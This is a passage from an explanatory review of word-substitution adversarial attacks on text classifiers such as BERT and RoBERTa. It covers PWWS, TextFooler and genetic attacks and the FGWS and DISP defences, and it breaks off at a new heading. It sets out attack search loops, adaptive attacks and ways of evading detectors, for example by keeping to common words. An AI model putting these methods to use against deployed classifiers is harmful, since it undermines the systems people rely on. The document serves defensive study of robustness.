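# Detecting and undoing word-substitution attacks on text classifiers

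## How word-substitution attacks work and where a defence can intervene

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail. Most are neural networks trained on texts that people have labelled. A word-substitution attack causes a classifier to mislabel a text by replacing a few words with near-synonyms, chosen so that a human reader would still give the text its original label. A defence can change how the classifier is trained, or it can leave the training mostly alone and work on the incoming text or on the classifier's response to that text.

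Researchers built the standard attacks between 2018 and 2020 and tested them on the classifiers of the time: convolutional networks, which pick up short runs of neighbouring words; recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process a text one word after another; and BERT and RoBERTa, larger networks first trained to predict hidden words in large amounts of text.

### The attack loop

The network computes a number called a logit for each category, and a higher logit means the text fits that category better. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the logits are a for positive and b for negative, the probability of "positive" is e^a / (e^a + e^b). The classifier chooses the category with the highest probability as the label, and that probability is its confidence.

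An attacker needs only to submit texts and see the classifier's probabilities. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, assumed this level of access, with no knowledge of the network's design, parameters or training data. The attacker changes a word, checks whether confidence in the true label has dropped, keeps the change if it has, and repeats until the predicted label changes.

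In an example from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020), RoBERTa labels the sentence "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. After two substitutions, the sentence reads "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa labels it negative with 56.3% confidence. The gap between the two logits has gone from about 7 in favour of "positive" to about 0.25 in favour of "negative". The final confidence is low because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text just on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary.

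The attack in this case is PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced. It works in four steps on a text x with true label y:

1. For each word, try every synonym and keep the one that lowers P(y | x) the most. Call that drop ΔP.
2. For each word, replace it with an "unknown" marker and record how far P(y | x) falls. This is the word's saliency, a measure of how much the classifier relies on it.
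3. Pass the saliencies of all the words through a softmax and multiply each result by the ΔP of the same word.
4. Make the chosen substitutions in descending order of this product, and stop when the label changes.

Such shortcuts are necessary because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. If each word of a 17-word sentence has eight substitutes, there are 357,000 ways to change up to three words, and a 200-word review has far too many combinations to try. A greedy search, which settles one word at a time, needs at most about as many queries as the number of words multiplied by the number of synonyms per word, and often far fewer in practice. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) counted 166 queries per text against BERT on film reviews averaging 20 words, and 1,134 on reviews averaging 215.

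### Where the substitutes come from

A word's synonym set is the set of words that may replace it, and the attacker chooses where these words come from. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database of English that groups words by sense. "Smart" and "impertinent" share a sense (a smart reply), and so do "sweet" and "odoriferous" (a sweet smell). PWWS does not check which sense the sentence uses, so it can choose a replacement that doesn't fit. It replaces the name of a person or place with a frequent name of the same type from texts of other categories, even though the two names are not synonyms.

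Word vectors offer a larger supply of substitutes. GloVe, a widely used collection, represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that occur near it, so words used in similar contexts lie close together. Antonyms can also lie close together because they occur in similar contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive". An attacker who substituted either word would reverse the meaning of the text.

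Mrkšić and colleagues' remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing word vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties. The first applies to known antonyms whose distance, defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, is below 1. The second applies to known synonyms whose distance is above 0. The third discourages words from moving away from their original neighbours, to preserve what the original vectors captured. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", the last of which is not a synonym. Counter-fitted vectors became the usual source of substitutes for attacks, and several defences also use them.

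To test whether readers keep the original label, Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 attacked film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. Individual substitutions may still fail, and a reader might well hesitate over an "impertinent" comedy. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defences, therefore limited every attacker to 50 synonyms per word, a fixed share of changed words, a minimum similarity between the old text and the new, and a maximum number of queries. These limits keep the attacked texts readable, but they also weaken the attacks, so a defence will look better when tested under them than without them.

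### The attacks that recur in tests of defences

Besides PWWS, four attacks appear again and again.

TextFooler, from Jin and colleagues, ranks words by how much the classifier's output changes when each is deleted, then starts with the highest-ranked and tries replacing each with its neighbours in counter-fitted word embeddings. It rejects any replacement that has a different part of speech or changes the meaning of the whole sentence too much. It cut BERT's accuracy on one sample of film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words.

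The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of 60 altered copies of the text. It picks pairs of parents, favouring the copies that score highest for the wrong label, and builds each new copy by taking every word at random from one parent or the other. It then substitutes one more word in each new copy. Against a recurrent network, the attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews, compared with 52% for a greedy version that used the same substitutes. This suggests that swaps with little effect alone can have a large effect together.

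The particle swarm attack in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) also maintains many altered copies, but moves each one towards the best version it has reached and the best version in the whole swarm. Its substitutes come from HowNet, a database that annotates words with elementary units of meaning.

The hard-label attack (HLA) uses only the classifier's predicted label, so hiding the confidence scores does not prevent it. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) first replace words at random, up to 30% of them, until the label is wrong. They then restore as many original words as they can while keeping the label wrong, and use a genetic search to bring the remaining substitutes closer to the original meaning.

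All five attacks fit the scheme used in *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for running such attacks. Each attack consists of a goal, a way of swapping words, a set of constraints and a search method. A defence can interfere with the swaps or with the search, and the difference matters once the attacker can respond to the defence.

### Four places to intervene

Suppose the "impertinent odoriferous" sentence arrives at a classifier. A defender who never saw the original can do four things.

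The defender can use a detector to flag the text as probably tampered with, perhaps because "odoriferous" is so rare or because the classifier reacts to the text unusually. The system then rejects the text or passes it to a person.

In input purification, the defender rewrites the text before classifying it, for instance by turning "odoriferous" back into "sweet". The rewrite need not recover the original words, as long as the classifier gives the right label. With little extra work, the defender can also detect attacks by classifying the text before and after rewriting and flagging it if the classifier's output changes much.

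The defender can instead encode the text so that "sweet" and "odoriferous" get the same code. The classifier then receives the same input whichever word the text contains, so the attacker gains nothing by swapping them.

Finally, the defender can combine predictions over many randomly altered copies of the text. The system replaces or hides random words in each copy, classifies every copy, and combines the results by voting or summing the logits. The attacker's chosen combination of words rarely survives intact in most copies.

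Flagging and rewriting leave the classifier unchanged, although some versions require training a separate model to flag or rewrite texts. Encoding requires retraining the classifier, since it must learn from texts written in the new codes. Averaging sometimes requires retraining. The method in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) runs on an existing classifier, whereas methods that hide a large share of the words generally retrain the classifier on texts with gaps.

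Adversarial training trains the classifier itself to withstand attacks, using attacked texts or deliberately disturbed word vectors. Most of the work reviewed in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach. It adds no step when a new text arrives, but it requires retraining the model and, as Mozes and colleagues point out, typically knowing the attack beforehand.

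### Datasets

Four public datasets recur in the experiments. The table below gives the average text lengths that Jin, Zang, Wang, Li and their colleagues report, or the range where their figures differ.

| Dataset | Texts and task | Categories | Test texts | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Film reviews, by sentiment | 2 | 25,000 | 208–234 |
| SST-2 | Single sentences from film reviews, by sentiment | 2 | 1,821 | 17 |
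| AG's News | Titles and descriptions of news articles, by topic | 4 | 7,600 | 38–44 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Questions and answers, by topic | 10 | 60,000 | 32 |

Text length affects both the attacker and the defence. An attacker who may change 20% of the words can change three in an average SST-2 sentence and more than forty in an IMDb review, so Zang and colleagues regard the short sentences as harder to attack. But a long review also gives a defence more unaltered words to rely on.

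Attacks are slow, so researchers rarely run them on a whole test set. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 texts from each dataset, and Mozes and colleagues drew 2,000 from IMDb. With 1,000 texts, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between defences may be due to chance.

### Measures

If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attack then alters those 90 texts and changes the classifier's label on 50 of them, the after-attack accuracy is 40%, because the ten texts the classifier originally got wrong still count as errors. The attack's success rate is 50 out of 90, or 56%. If a defence then processes the attacked texts and the classifier labels 75 of the 100 correctly, the restored accuracy is 75%. Wang and colleagues call this last figure "detection accuracy", which is confusing because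 it measures whether the final label is correct, not whether the system noticed an attack.

Detection has measures of its own. The counts below are invented, for a detector that sees 100 attacked texts and 100 ordinary ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked texts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary texts | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of attacked texts that the detector flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary texts that it wrongly flags, here 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 90, or 89%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80), which comes to 84%.

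Two conventions affect how to read published scores. Mozes and colleagues count only successful attacks as attacked texts, so missing an altered text that the classifier still labels correctly doesn't lower a detector's score. They also test on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts, as in the table, and precision and F1 depend on that ratio.

### Static and adaptive attacks

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing which system was attacked. In a static attack, the attacker runs the search against the undefended classifier, and the researchers then test the defence on the resulting texts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack for the classifier and its defence together, or runs the search against the two combined. Wang and colleagues call the two tests static and targeted attack evaluation, and credit the distinction to earlier work by Si and colleagues.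 ("Targeted" more often describes an attack that aims for a particular wrong label.) They observed that previous work on detecting attacked texts had considered only the static case.

In the romantic comedy example, a static attacker settles on "odoriferous" because it fools bare RoBERTa, and a defence that turns the word back into "sweet" defeats the attack. An adaptive attacker tries "odoriferous" on the defended system, sees that confidence in "positive" has hardly moved, and goes on to another synonym that the defence leaves alone. The search loop is the same as before, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the defence works. Anyone who queries a deployed service gets the defended system's answers, so a static attacker also needs a copy of the bare classifier or a close enough imitation.

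## Detecting attacks by their rare words

The words that an attack inserts are usually rarer than the words it removes, as with "odoriferous" in place of "sweet". Mozes and colleagues measured this difference and used it to build a detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), published in 2021. FGWS requires word counts from the classifier's training data and a source of synonyms. It needs no extra training and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

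### The frequency gap

Mozes and colleagues attacked RoBERTa, a convolutional network and an LSTM with PWWS, the genetic attack and two simpler baselines, random replacement and prioritised replacement. Random replacement swaps randomly chosen words for randomly chosen WordNet synonyms. Prioritised replacement also picks words at random, but replaces each with the synonym that most lowers the classifier's confidence. For each word that an attack removed or inserted, Mozes and colleagues computed a log frequency, φ(x) = ln(1 + number of times x occurs in the training data). A word that never occurs in the training data (an out-of-vocabulary word) has a log frequency of 0.

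When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDb, the words it replaced had a mean log frequency of 6.9, and their substitutes had a mean of 4.4. This means that a typical replaced word occurs about 990 times in the training reviews and a typical substitute about 80 times. The other attacks on RoBERTa follow the same pattern.

| Dataset | Attack | Mean log frequency, originals | Mean log frequency, substitutes | Effect size d | d without out-of-vocabulary words |
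|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Prioritised | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | Random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Prioritised | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by the typical spread of the log frequencies around them. If the log frequencies in both sets of words follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen substitute is rarer than a randomly chosen original about 76% of the time when d = 1.0. When d = 0.4, the figure is about 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

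Out-of-vocabulary words account for much of the gap on SST-2 but little of it on IMDb. The SST-2 training data contain only 13,845 different words, against 64,824 for IMDb, so a synonym from WordNet is more likely to be missing from SST-2's. Out-of-vocabulary words count as 0, so comparing the averages with and without them gives an estimate of how common they are. By this estimate, they make up about 12% of PWWS's substitutes on IMDb, about 27% on SST-2, and nearly half of those made by random replacement on SST-2.

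### Where the gap comes from

The table gives little support to the idea that attacks succeed by seeking out rare words that the classifier handles badly. Random replacement ignores the classifier when it picks a substitute, yet it shows a larger gap than PWWS. This is partly because random replacement also starts from more common words (7.6 against 6.9). The comparison is cleaner in the first version of the paper (April 2020), where Mozes and colleagues restricted random replacement to the same parts of speech as PWWS. The mean log frequency then fell by 2.5 under random replacement and by 2.3 under PWWS, both against BERT on IMDb.

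Most of the gap more likely comes from the synonym lists than from the attacker's search. A word picked from a review tends to be common, because common words make up most of any text. A thesaurus lists each synonym once, however rarely it is used, so its entries tend to be rarer. The attacker's search may widen the gap further. Against the LSTM on IMDb, prioritised replacement produced rarer substitutes than random replacement did (2.8 against 3.5), but in the first version of the paper the two differed by only 0.1.

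People who attack by hand leave a much smaller frequency gap between the original words and their substitutes, which fits this explanation. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) analysed attacks on RoBERTa by 43 crowdworkers, who chose replacements from their own vocabulary. The workers' substitutes were a little over half as frequent as the originals (d = 0.2), whereas TextFooler's were about a twelfth as frequent (d = 0.8). The gap for each automated attack was also about the same whether the attack succeeded or failed, although one would expect a difference if rarity decided the outcome.

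Rarity alone does some damage. In the 2020 version, Mozes and colleagues tried an attack that picks words at random and always inserts the rarest candidate. It changed BERT's label on 17% of IMDb reviews, compared with 5% for an attack using random synonyms, although the two attacks drew on somewhat different synonym sets. When the attack kept only the substitutions that lowered BERT's confidence, its success rate rose to 55%. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, also made random substitutions in IMDb reviews and found classifiers less accurate when the substitutions lowered word frequency than when they raised it.

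Bad synonyms may matter as much as rare ones in detecting attacks. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) combined people's ratings of individual substitutions with a probabilistic analysis, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they examined did not preserve the meaning. Their standard was stricter than that of Alzantot and colleagues, whose volunteers judged only the sentiment of a whole review. The finding suggests that FGWS succeeds partly because attacks insert words that a careful writer would not choose.

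### How FGWS works

FGWS replaces the rare words in a text with more common, related words and checks whether the classifier's confidence in its original label drops. We write f(X)_y for the probability that the classifier assigns to label y given text X.

1. Classify the text X and call the predicted label y.
2. Select the rare words, which are all words x with φ(x) < δ. The frequency threshold δ is a setting that the defender chooses.
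3. For each rare word, collect a candidate set S(x) from its WordNet synonyms and its K nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors.
4. Find the most frequent candidate, x′ = argmax φ(w) over all w in S(x), and substitute it if φ(x′) > φ(x). Call the rewritten text X′.
5. Classify X′ and flag the original input as attacked if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ, where γ is a second threshold between 0 and 1.

RoBERTa labels the attacked sentence "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy" negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS replaces "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet". It leaves the other words alone, either because they are common enough or because they have no candidate that is more common. This restores the original sentence exactly, and RoBERTa labels it positive with 99.9% confidence. The probability of "negative" drops from 0.563 to 0.001, so FGWS flags the input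 for any γ below 0.562.

Such an exact recovery is not guaranteed. Synonymy in WordNet is symmetric, so when an attack replaces "sweet" with its WordNet synonym "odoriferous", the candidates for "odoriferous" should include "sweet". But FGWS chooses "sweet" only if no other candidate is more frequent.

FGWS can restore a classifier's original label without reversing every substitution, as one long IMDb review in the paper's appendix shows. PWWS changed RoBERTa's label for the review from positive to negative. Among other changes, it turned "good fun" into "undecomposed fun", "wonderful" into "tremendous", and "check it out" into "stop it out". FGWS put "good" back but left "tremendous" and "stop" in place. It also altered words that the attack had not changed, turning "identifying traits" into "place traits" and "stoop" into "sit". RoBERTa still labeled the resulting text positive, with 88.9%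 confidence.

### Setting the thresholds

To choose δ, Mozes and colleagues ran prioritised replacement on held-out texts. They tried δ at every tenth percentile of the log frequencies in the training data and kept the value that gave the best detection. They set γ so that FGWS flagged no more than 10% of the ordinary held-out texts. K was 6 for IMDb and 8 for SST-2, matching the average number of WordNet synonyms per word.

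FGWS therefore needs some attacked texts for tuning, though a crude attack can supply them. The 2020 version also describes a trade-off in choosing δ. A higher δ lets FGWS rewrite more words, and detection generally improved as δ rose, until δ reached the 100th percentile and even the most frequent words could be rewritten. On SST-2, however, the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary texts after rewriting tended to fall as δ rose. On IMDb, it held steady up to the 40th percentile, fluctuated slightly after that, and collapsed only at the 100th.

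### Detection results

The table gives the results for RoBERTa, whose clean accuracy was 93.4% on IMDb and 94.9% on SST-2. FGWS wrongly flagged 9.3% of ordinary texts on IMDb and 11.4% on SST-2.

| Dataset | Attack | After-attack accuracy (%) | Restored accuracy (%) | True positive rate (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 87.3 | 91.0 | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| IMDb | Prioritised | 41.5 | 85.9 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
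| IMDb | Genetic | 47.7 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 41.0 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 82.3 |
| SST-2 | Random | 87.2 | 90.0 | 61.3 | 71.0 |
| SST-2 | Prioritised | 68.9 | 84.8 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 40.8 | 61.7 | 57.0 | 67.7 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 57.4 | 78.2 | 65.6 | 74.2 |

FGWS does best on prioritised replacement, the attack that Mozes and colleagues used for tuning, so those two rows probably overstate its performance. PWWS and the genetic attack are more informative tests. Rewriting restored about two thirds of the accuracy lost to PWWS on IMDb, but only about two fifths of the accuracy lost to the genetic attack on SST-2. The weaker results on SST-2 fit the frequency analysis, since the substitutes that do occur in its training data are not much rarer than the original words. FGWS had a higher F1 score than DISP, a pair of BERT models trained to find and replace altered words,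 in six of these eight tests.

For the convolutional network and the LSTM, Mozes and colleagues compared FGWS with a simpler method, naive word substitution (NWS). NWS replaces only out-of-vocabulary words, and it picks a random related word from the training vocabulary instead of the most frequent one. It was far less effective on IMDb, where the genetic attack cut the LSTM's accuracy to 1.2%, NWS raised it to 10.9% and FGWS raised it to 54.9%. NWS detected PWWS attacks on the convolutional network with an F1 score of 45.4%, compared with 83.9% for FGWS. Only about a tenth of PWWS's substitutes in that test were out-of-vocabulary words, so NWS left most of them unchanged. The two methods were closer on SST-2, where NWS had the higher F1 score against random replacement on both networks. Nearly half of the substitutes there were out-of-vocabulary words.

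A false positive rate of about 10% is too high for many uses, so Mozes and colleagues repeated the RoBERTa tests with γ set to give rates of about 1% and 5%. Across the attacks and the two settings, FGWS detected between 33.6% and 90.0% of attacked texts on IMDb, and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2. The 2020 version of the paper reported worse results for BERT on SST-2, where FGWS caught 21% to 25% of attacked texts at a false positive rate of 4% to 5%. That version also tried a rule without γ, which flags a text whenever rewriting changes its label. On IMDb this rule caught 63.8% of PWWS attacks on BERT and wrongly flagged 1.3% of ordinary reviews, which may be a better trade-off than the tuned threshold gives.

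Classifying every incoming text in its rewritten form can also cause errors on ordinary texts. In the final version, RoBERTa's accuracy on unattacked text fell by only 0.2 percentage points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2, and the largest drop was 2.9 points, for the LSTM on SST-2. In the 2020 test, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell by 4.7 points, from 92.2% to 87.5%. Mozes and colleagues used 16 GloVe neighbours per word in 2020 and 8 in the later test. This may explain part of the improvement, but they also changed the classifier. A defender can avoid the loss by using the rewritten text only for detection and keeping the original label for any text that FGWS does not flag.

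### False alarms and misses

FGWS often alters unattacked texts, usually without raising a false alarm. In one such IMDb review, it changed "plotless" to "unwatchable" and "cheesey" to "cheesy", and RoBERTa stayed 99.9% confident that the review was negative. False alarms occur when the classifier relied heavily on the altered words, or when a replacement has a different meaning.

One SST-2 sentence describes a film as "a tony hawk skating video" with war footage, set to "jersey shore techno". RoBERTa correctly labelled it negative with 83.6% confidence. FGWS changed the skateboarder Tony Hawk to "kevin pitch" and the music to "new sea music", and RoBERTa then labelled the sentence positive. FGWS handles names particularly badly because many are rare in the training data and their nearest neighbours among word vectors are often other names. In a favourable review of a concert DVD, FGWS changed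 "wholeheartedly recommend" to "disagree recommend" and "a small consolation" to "a small win". RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive with 99.4% confidence to negative with 50.1%. "Disagree" presumably came from the GloVe vectors, and counter-fitted vectors might have prevented that substitution.

Some attacks escape detection because the substitute is rarer than the original but still fairly common. The genetic attack changed RoBERTa's label on a review of a horror film by turning "the same old killings" into "the same ancient killings". "Old" occurs about 3,000 times in the IMDb training data and "ancient" about 160 times. FGWS left the review unchanged because "ancient" is too common to count as rare, and without access to the original word it can't measure the drop in frequency. The substitution of "stop" for "check" is even harder to catch, because "stop" is the more frequent word.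 An attacker could exploit this by deliberately keeping to common words, but would have fewer substitutes to choose from.

FGWS's rewriting can strengthen an attack. PWWS made RoBERTa classify "the spark of special anime magic here is unmistakable and hard to resist" as negative by changing "magic" to "deception", "hard" to "laborious" and "resist" to "hold". FGWS left all three substitutions in place and replaced "unmistakable", which PWWS had not changed, with "subtle". RoBERTa's confidence in the wrong label rose from 84.4% to 97.8%.

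### Rare combinations of common words

A common word can still be out of place in its sentence, and counting word sequences can detect some of these cases. Using texts from IMDb and AG's News, Lu and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier against six attacks, including PWWS, TextFooler and the genetic and particle swarm attacks. For each text, they computed Φₙ, the average number of times its sequences of n consecutive words occur in the training data, and compared the value before and after the attack.

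| Length of sequence | Attacked texts with lower Φₙ (%) | Unchanged (%) | Higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 91.3 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Pairs | 93.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Three words | 87.3 | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| Four words | 72.6 | 26.2 | 1.2 |

In one example, an attack replaces "impressed" with "stunning" in the sentence "even very small children will be impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" occurs 22 times in the training data and "impressed" only 6, so the single-word count goes up. But the two pairs that "impressed" forms with its neighbours occur once and four times, while "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur.

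Pairs are only slightly better than single words on this measure, and they would miss nonsense like "stop it out", because "stop it" and "it out" are both ordinary pairs. For longer sequences, there is too little data. In 97% of the cases where the frequency did not change, neither the old sequence nor the new one occurred in the training data. The comparison also requires the original text, which a detector does not have. Ordinary reviews contain many unseen pairs too, so a detector based on pairs would have to tell harmless ones from suspicious ones. Lu and colleagues used the finding for adversarial training instead of building a detector. Changing the training texts to lower the frequency of their word pairs protected classifiers about as well as the usual method, which changes the texts to raise the classifier's error.

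Some more recent detectors use a language model to check how well words fit their context. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) hides words and fills the gaps with a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their surroundings. *RTD-Guard* (2026) looks for words that fit their context badly enough to seem like replacements. FGWS has become a standard point of comparison. The masked language model paper includes it as a baseline, with the caveat that it suits only attacks on whole words, and *RedHerring Attack* (2025) tests the reliability of three attack detectors, including FGWS.

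## Training a model to find and replace altered words

A model that uses the surrounding words has a better chance of detecting the misplaced "stop" in "decided to stop it out", which word counts cannot detect. When Mozes and colleagues ran DISP on the review containing this phrase, it changed "stop" to "out". The result, "decided to out it out", is still ungrammatical, but after this and several other replacements RoBERTa labelled the review positive again.

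*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DISP, a form of input purification, as an alternative to adversarial training.

### How DISP works

DISP consists of an index of word vectors and two BERT models, a discriminator and an estimator. It processes a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

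1. The discriminator turns each token into a vector T of 768 numbers that depends on the token's context. It then computes one score for "unaltered", w₀·T + b₀, and one for "altered", w₁·T + b₁. The token becomes a suspect if the second score is higher.
2. For each suspect, the estimator takes the two tokens on either side and puts a mask in the suspect's place. From these five positions it predicts a vector e of 300 numbers for the missing word.
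3. A nearest-neighbour search finds the word whose vector lies closest to e in fastText, a public collection of word vectors. DISP puts that word into the text.
4. The target classifier labels the rewritten text.

The estimator predicts a vector because Zhou and colleagues doubted that a defender would have enough text to train a model that names the exact word. They assumed that a word of similar meaning would be enough for the classifier. But DISP masks the suspicious word and predicts a replacement from the surrounding words, so the estimator can't use the suspicious word itself, even though a near-synonym still carries most of the original meaning. FGWS does use the suspicious word, by looking for its synonyms.

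To train the discriminator, Zhou and colleagues generated new altered texts in every pass through the training data. They inserted a character, deleted one, swapped two adjacent characters, replaced a word with a random word, or replaced it with one of its ten nearest neighbours among the word vectors. Only the last method resembles the attacks described so far. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the discriminator gives to the right answer for a token.

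The estimator can learn from ordinary text. A window of five tokens slides along the text, and the middle token of each window is the prediction target. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted vector e and that token's actual vector.

Zhou and colleagues linked neighbouring vectors in a layered graph, so that the search can move from one vector to another closer to e. For a collection of n vectors, each k numbers long, the search takes time proportional to about k log n per suspect, while comparing e with every vector would take time proportional to kn. The search is approximate, so it may miss the nearest vector. Building the graph takes time proportional to kn log n, but the defender does it only once.

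### Finding the altered word and recovering the label

Zhou and colleagues measured how well the discriminator picks out altered tokens and how accurately BERT classifies the rewritten texts. These two results can differ widely. In the table, the true positive rate, precision and F1 score are calculated per token, not per text.

| Dataset | Substitution | Precision | True positive rate | F1 | BERT, no attack (%) | BERT, attacked (%) | After DISP (%) |
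|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Random word | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 92.3 | 53.9 | 77.7 |
| SST-2 | Nearby word | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 92.3 | 65.6 | 77.8 |
| IMDb | Random word | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 94.3 | 84.7 | 92.8 |
| IMDb | Nearby word | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 94.3 | 86.2 | 93.5 |

DISP missed about four fifths of the tokens altered by nearby-word substitution on IMDb, and about four fifths of the tokens it flagged were unaltered. It still recovered 90% of the accuracy that BERT had lost. On SST-2 it found altered tokens far more reliably but recovered only 46% of the lost accuracy.

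The attack explains much of this result. For each text, Zhou and colleagues drew 50 random variants and kept one that changed BERT's label, or the one with the lowest confidence if none did. Unlike PWWS, this attack does not search for the most harmful synonym of each word. BERT still labelled 86% of the IMDb reviews correctly after the attack, so for most of them DISP only had to avoid introducing errors. If a few random changes were enough to change the label of a long review, the review was probably already close to the decision boundary, and a few more changes could easily change the label back.

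A spelling checker that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison supports this. Its token F1 against nearby-word substitution on IMDb was only 0.01, yet it raised BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 87.5%. On SST-2 its F1 was 0.15, and it raised accuracy from 65.6% to 70.0%. Evidently, a defence can correct some predictions by changing words almost at random. Such changes are unlikely to explain all of DISP's gain on IMDb, which was much larger at seven points, though the spelling checker also damaged ordinary reviews and is an imperfect control. A better control would replace as many words as DISP does, chosen at random, but Zhou and colleagues did not try this.

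DISP was also tested on SST-2 with perfect replacement, where the true token was restored wherever the discriminator had flagged one. Averaged over all five kinds of alteration, accuracy was 84.3%, against 80.8% with DISP's own replacements. For nearby-word substitution, it rose only 1.4 points, from 77.8% to 79.2%. Wrongly flagged tokens do no harm in this test because they are replaced with themselves, so the remaining gap to 92.3% must come mostly from altered tokens that the discriminator missed. By this estimate, when nearby words are substituted in these short sentences, missed words lower DISP's accuracy by about 13 points and poor replacements lower it by between one and two.

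Individual texts show how loosely the two are connected. In the romantic comedy example, DISP changed "impertinent" to "little", missed "odoriferous" and replaced "a", which had not been altered, with "the". RoBERTa labelled the result, "the little odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", positive with 79.3% confidence.

The genetic attack had made RoBERTa label the negative horror film review with the "ancient killings" as positive. DISP left "ancient" in place but changed "it s not a repulsive film" to "it 's not a good film". RoBERTa then labeled the review negative again with 99.5% confidence, partly because DISP had reversed something the reviewer had said.

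DISP can also find every altered word but replace some of them with the wrong words. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the attack inserted a stray letter into three words of "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior". DISP found all three and restored "painfully", but it replaced "funny" with "silly" and "bad" with "one", and BERT labelled the positive sentence negative. The estimator had little usable context for "funny" because the neighbouring word "painfully" was also misspelt. "Funny" and "silly" also occur in similar contexts, so their vectors probably lie close together, and the estimator's loss does not penalise replacements that change the sentiment.

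Unlike synonyms, misspellings keep most of the original word's letters, which a defender can use to recover it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), which repairs corrupted prompts for large language models, replaces each suspect word with the most frequent known word within two character edits. This restored the exact original for 67% of the corrupted words, but the detector also caused false repairs at a rate of 22% to 25%.

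DISP may not need the target classifier's own training data. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on IMDb and used it to protect a classifier for SST-2, the classifier's accuracy under nearby-word substitution was 76.8%, a percentage point lower than when they trained DISP on SST-2. Both datasets contain film reviews, so the result is little evidence that DISP would transfer to news or e-mail.

DISP rewrites any text in which it finds a suspect word, whether or not the text was attacked. In Zhou and colleagues' test on unattacked text, accuracy was unchanged on SST-2 and fell by half a point on IMDb. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, measured larger losses, including 1.5 points on SST-2 and 4.2 on another set of single-sentence reviews. They also objected to running two extra language models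 beside the classifier. Their system adds a second output to the classifier to predict whether the text as a whole has been attacked, and rewrites only the texts that this output flags.

### Choosing words by their influence on the classifier

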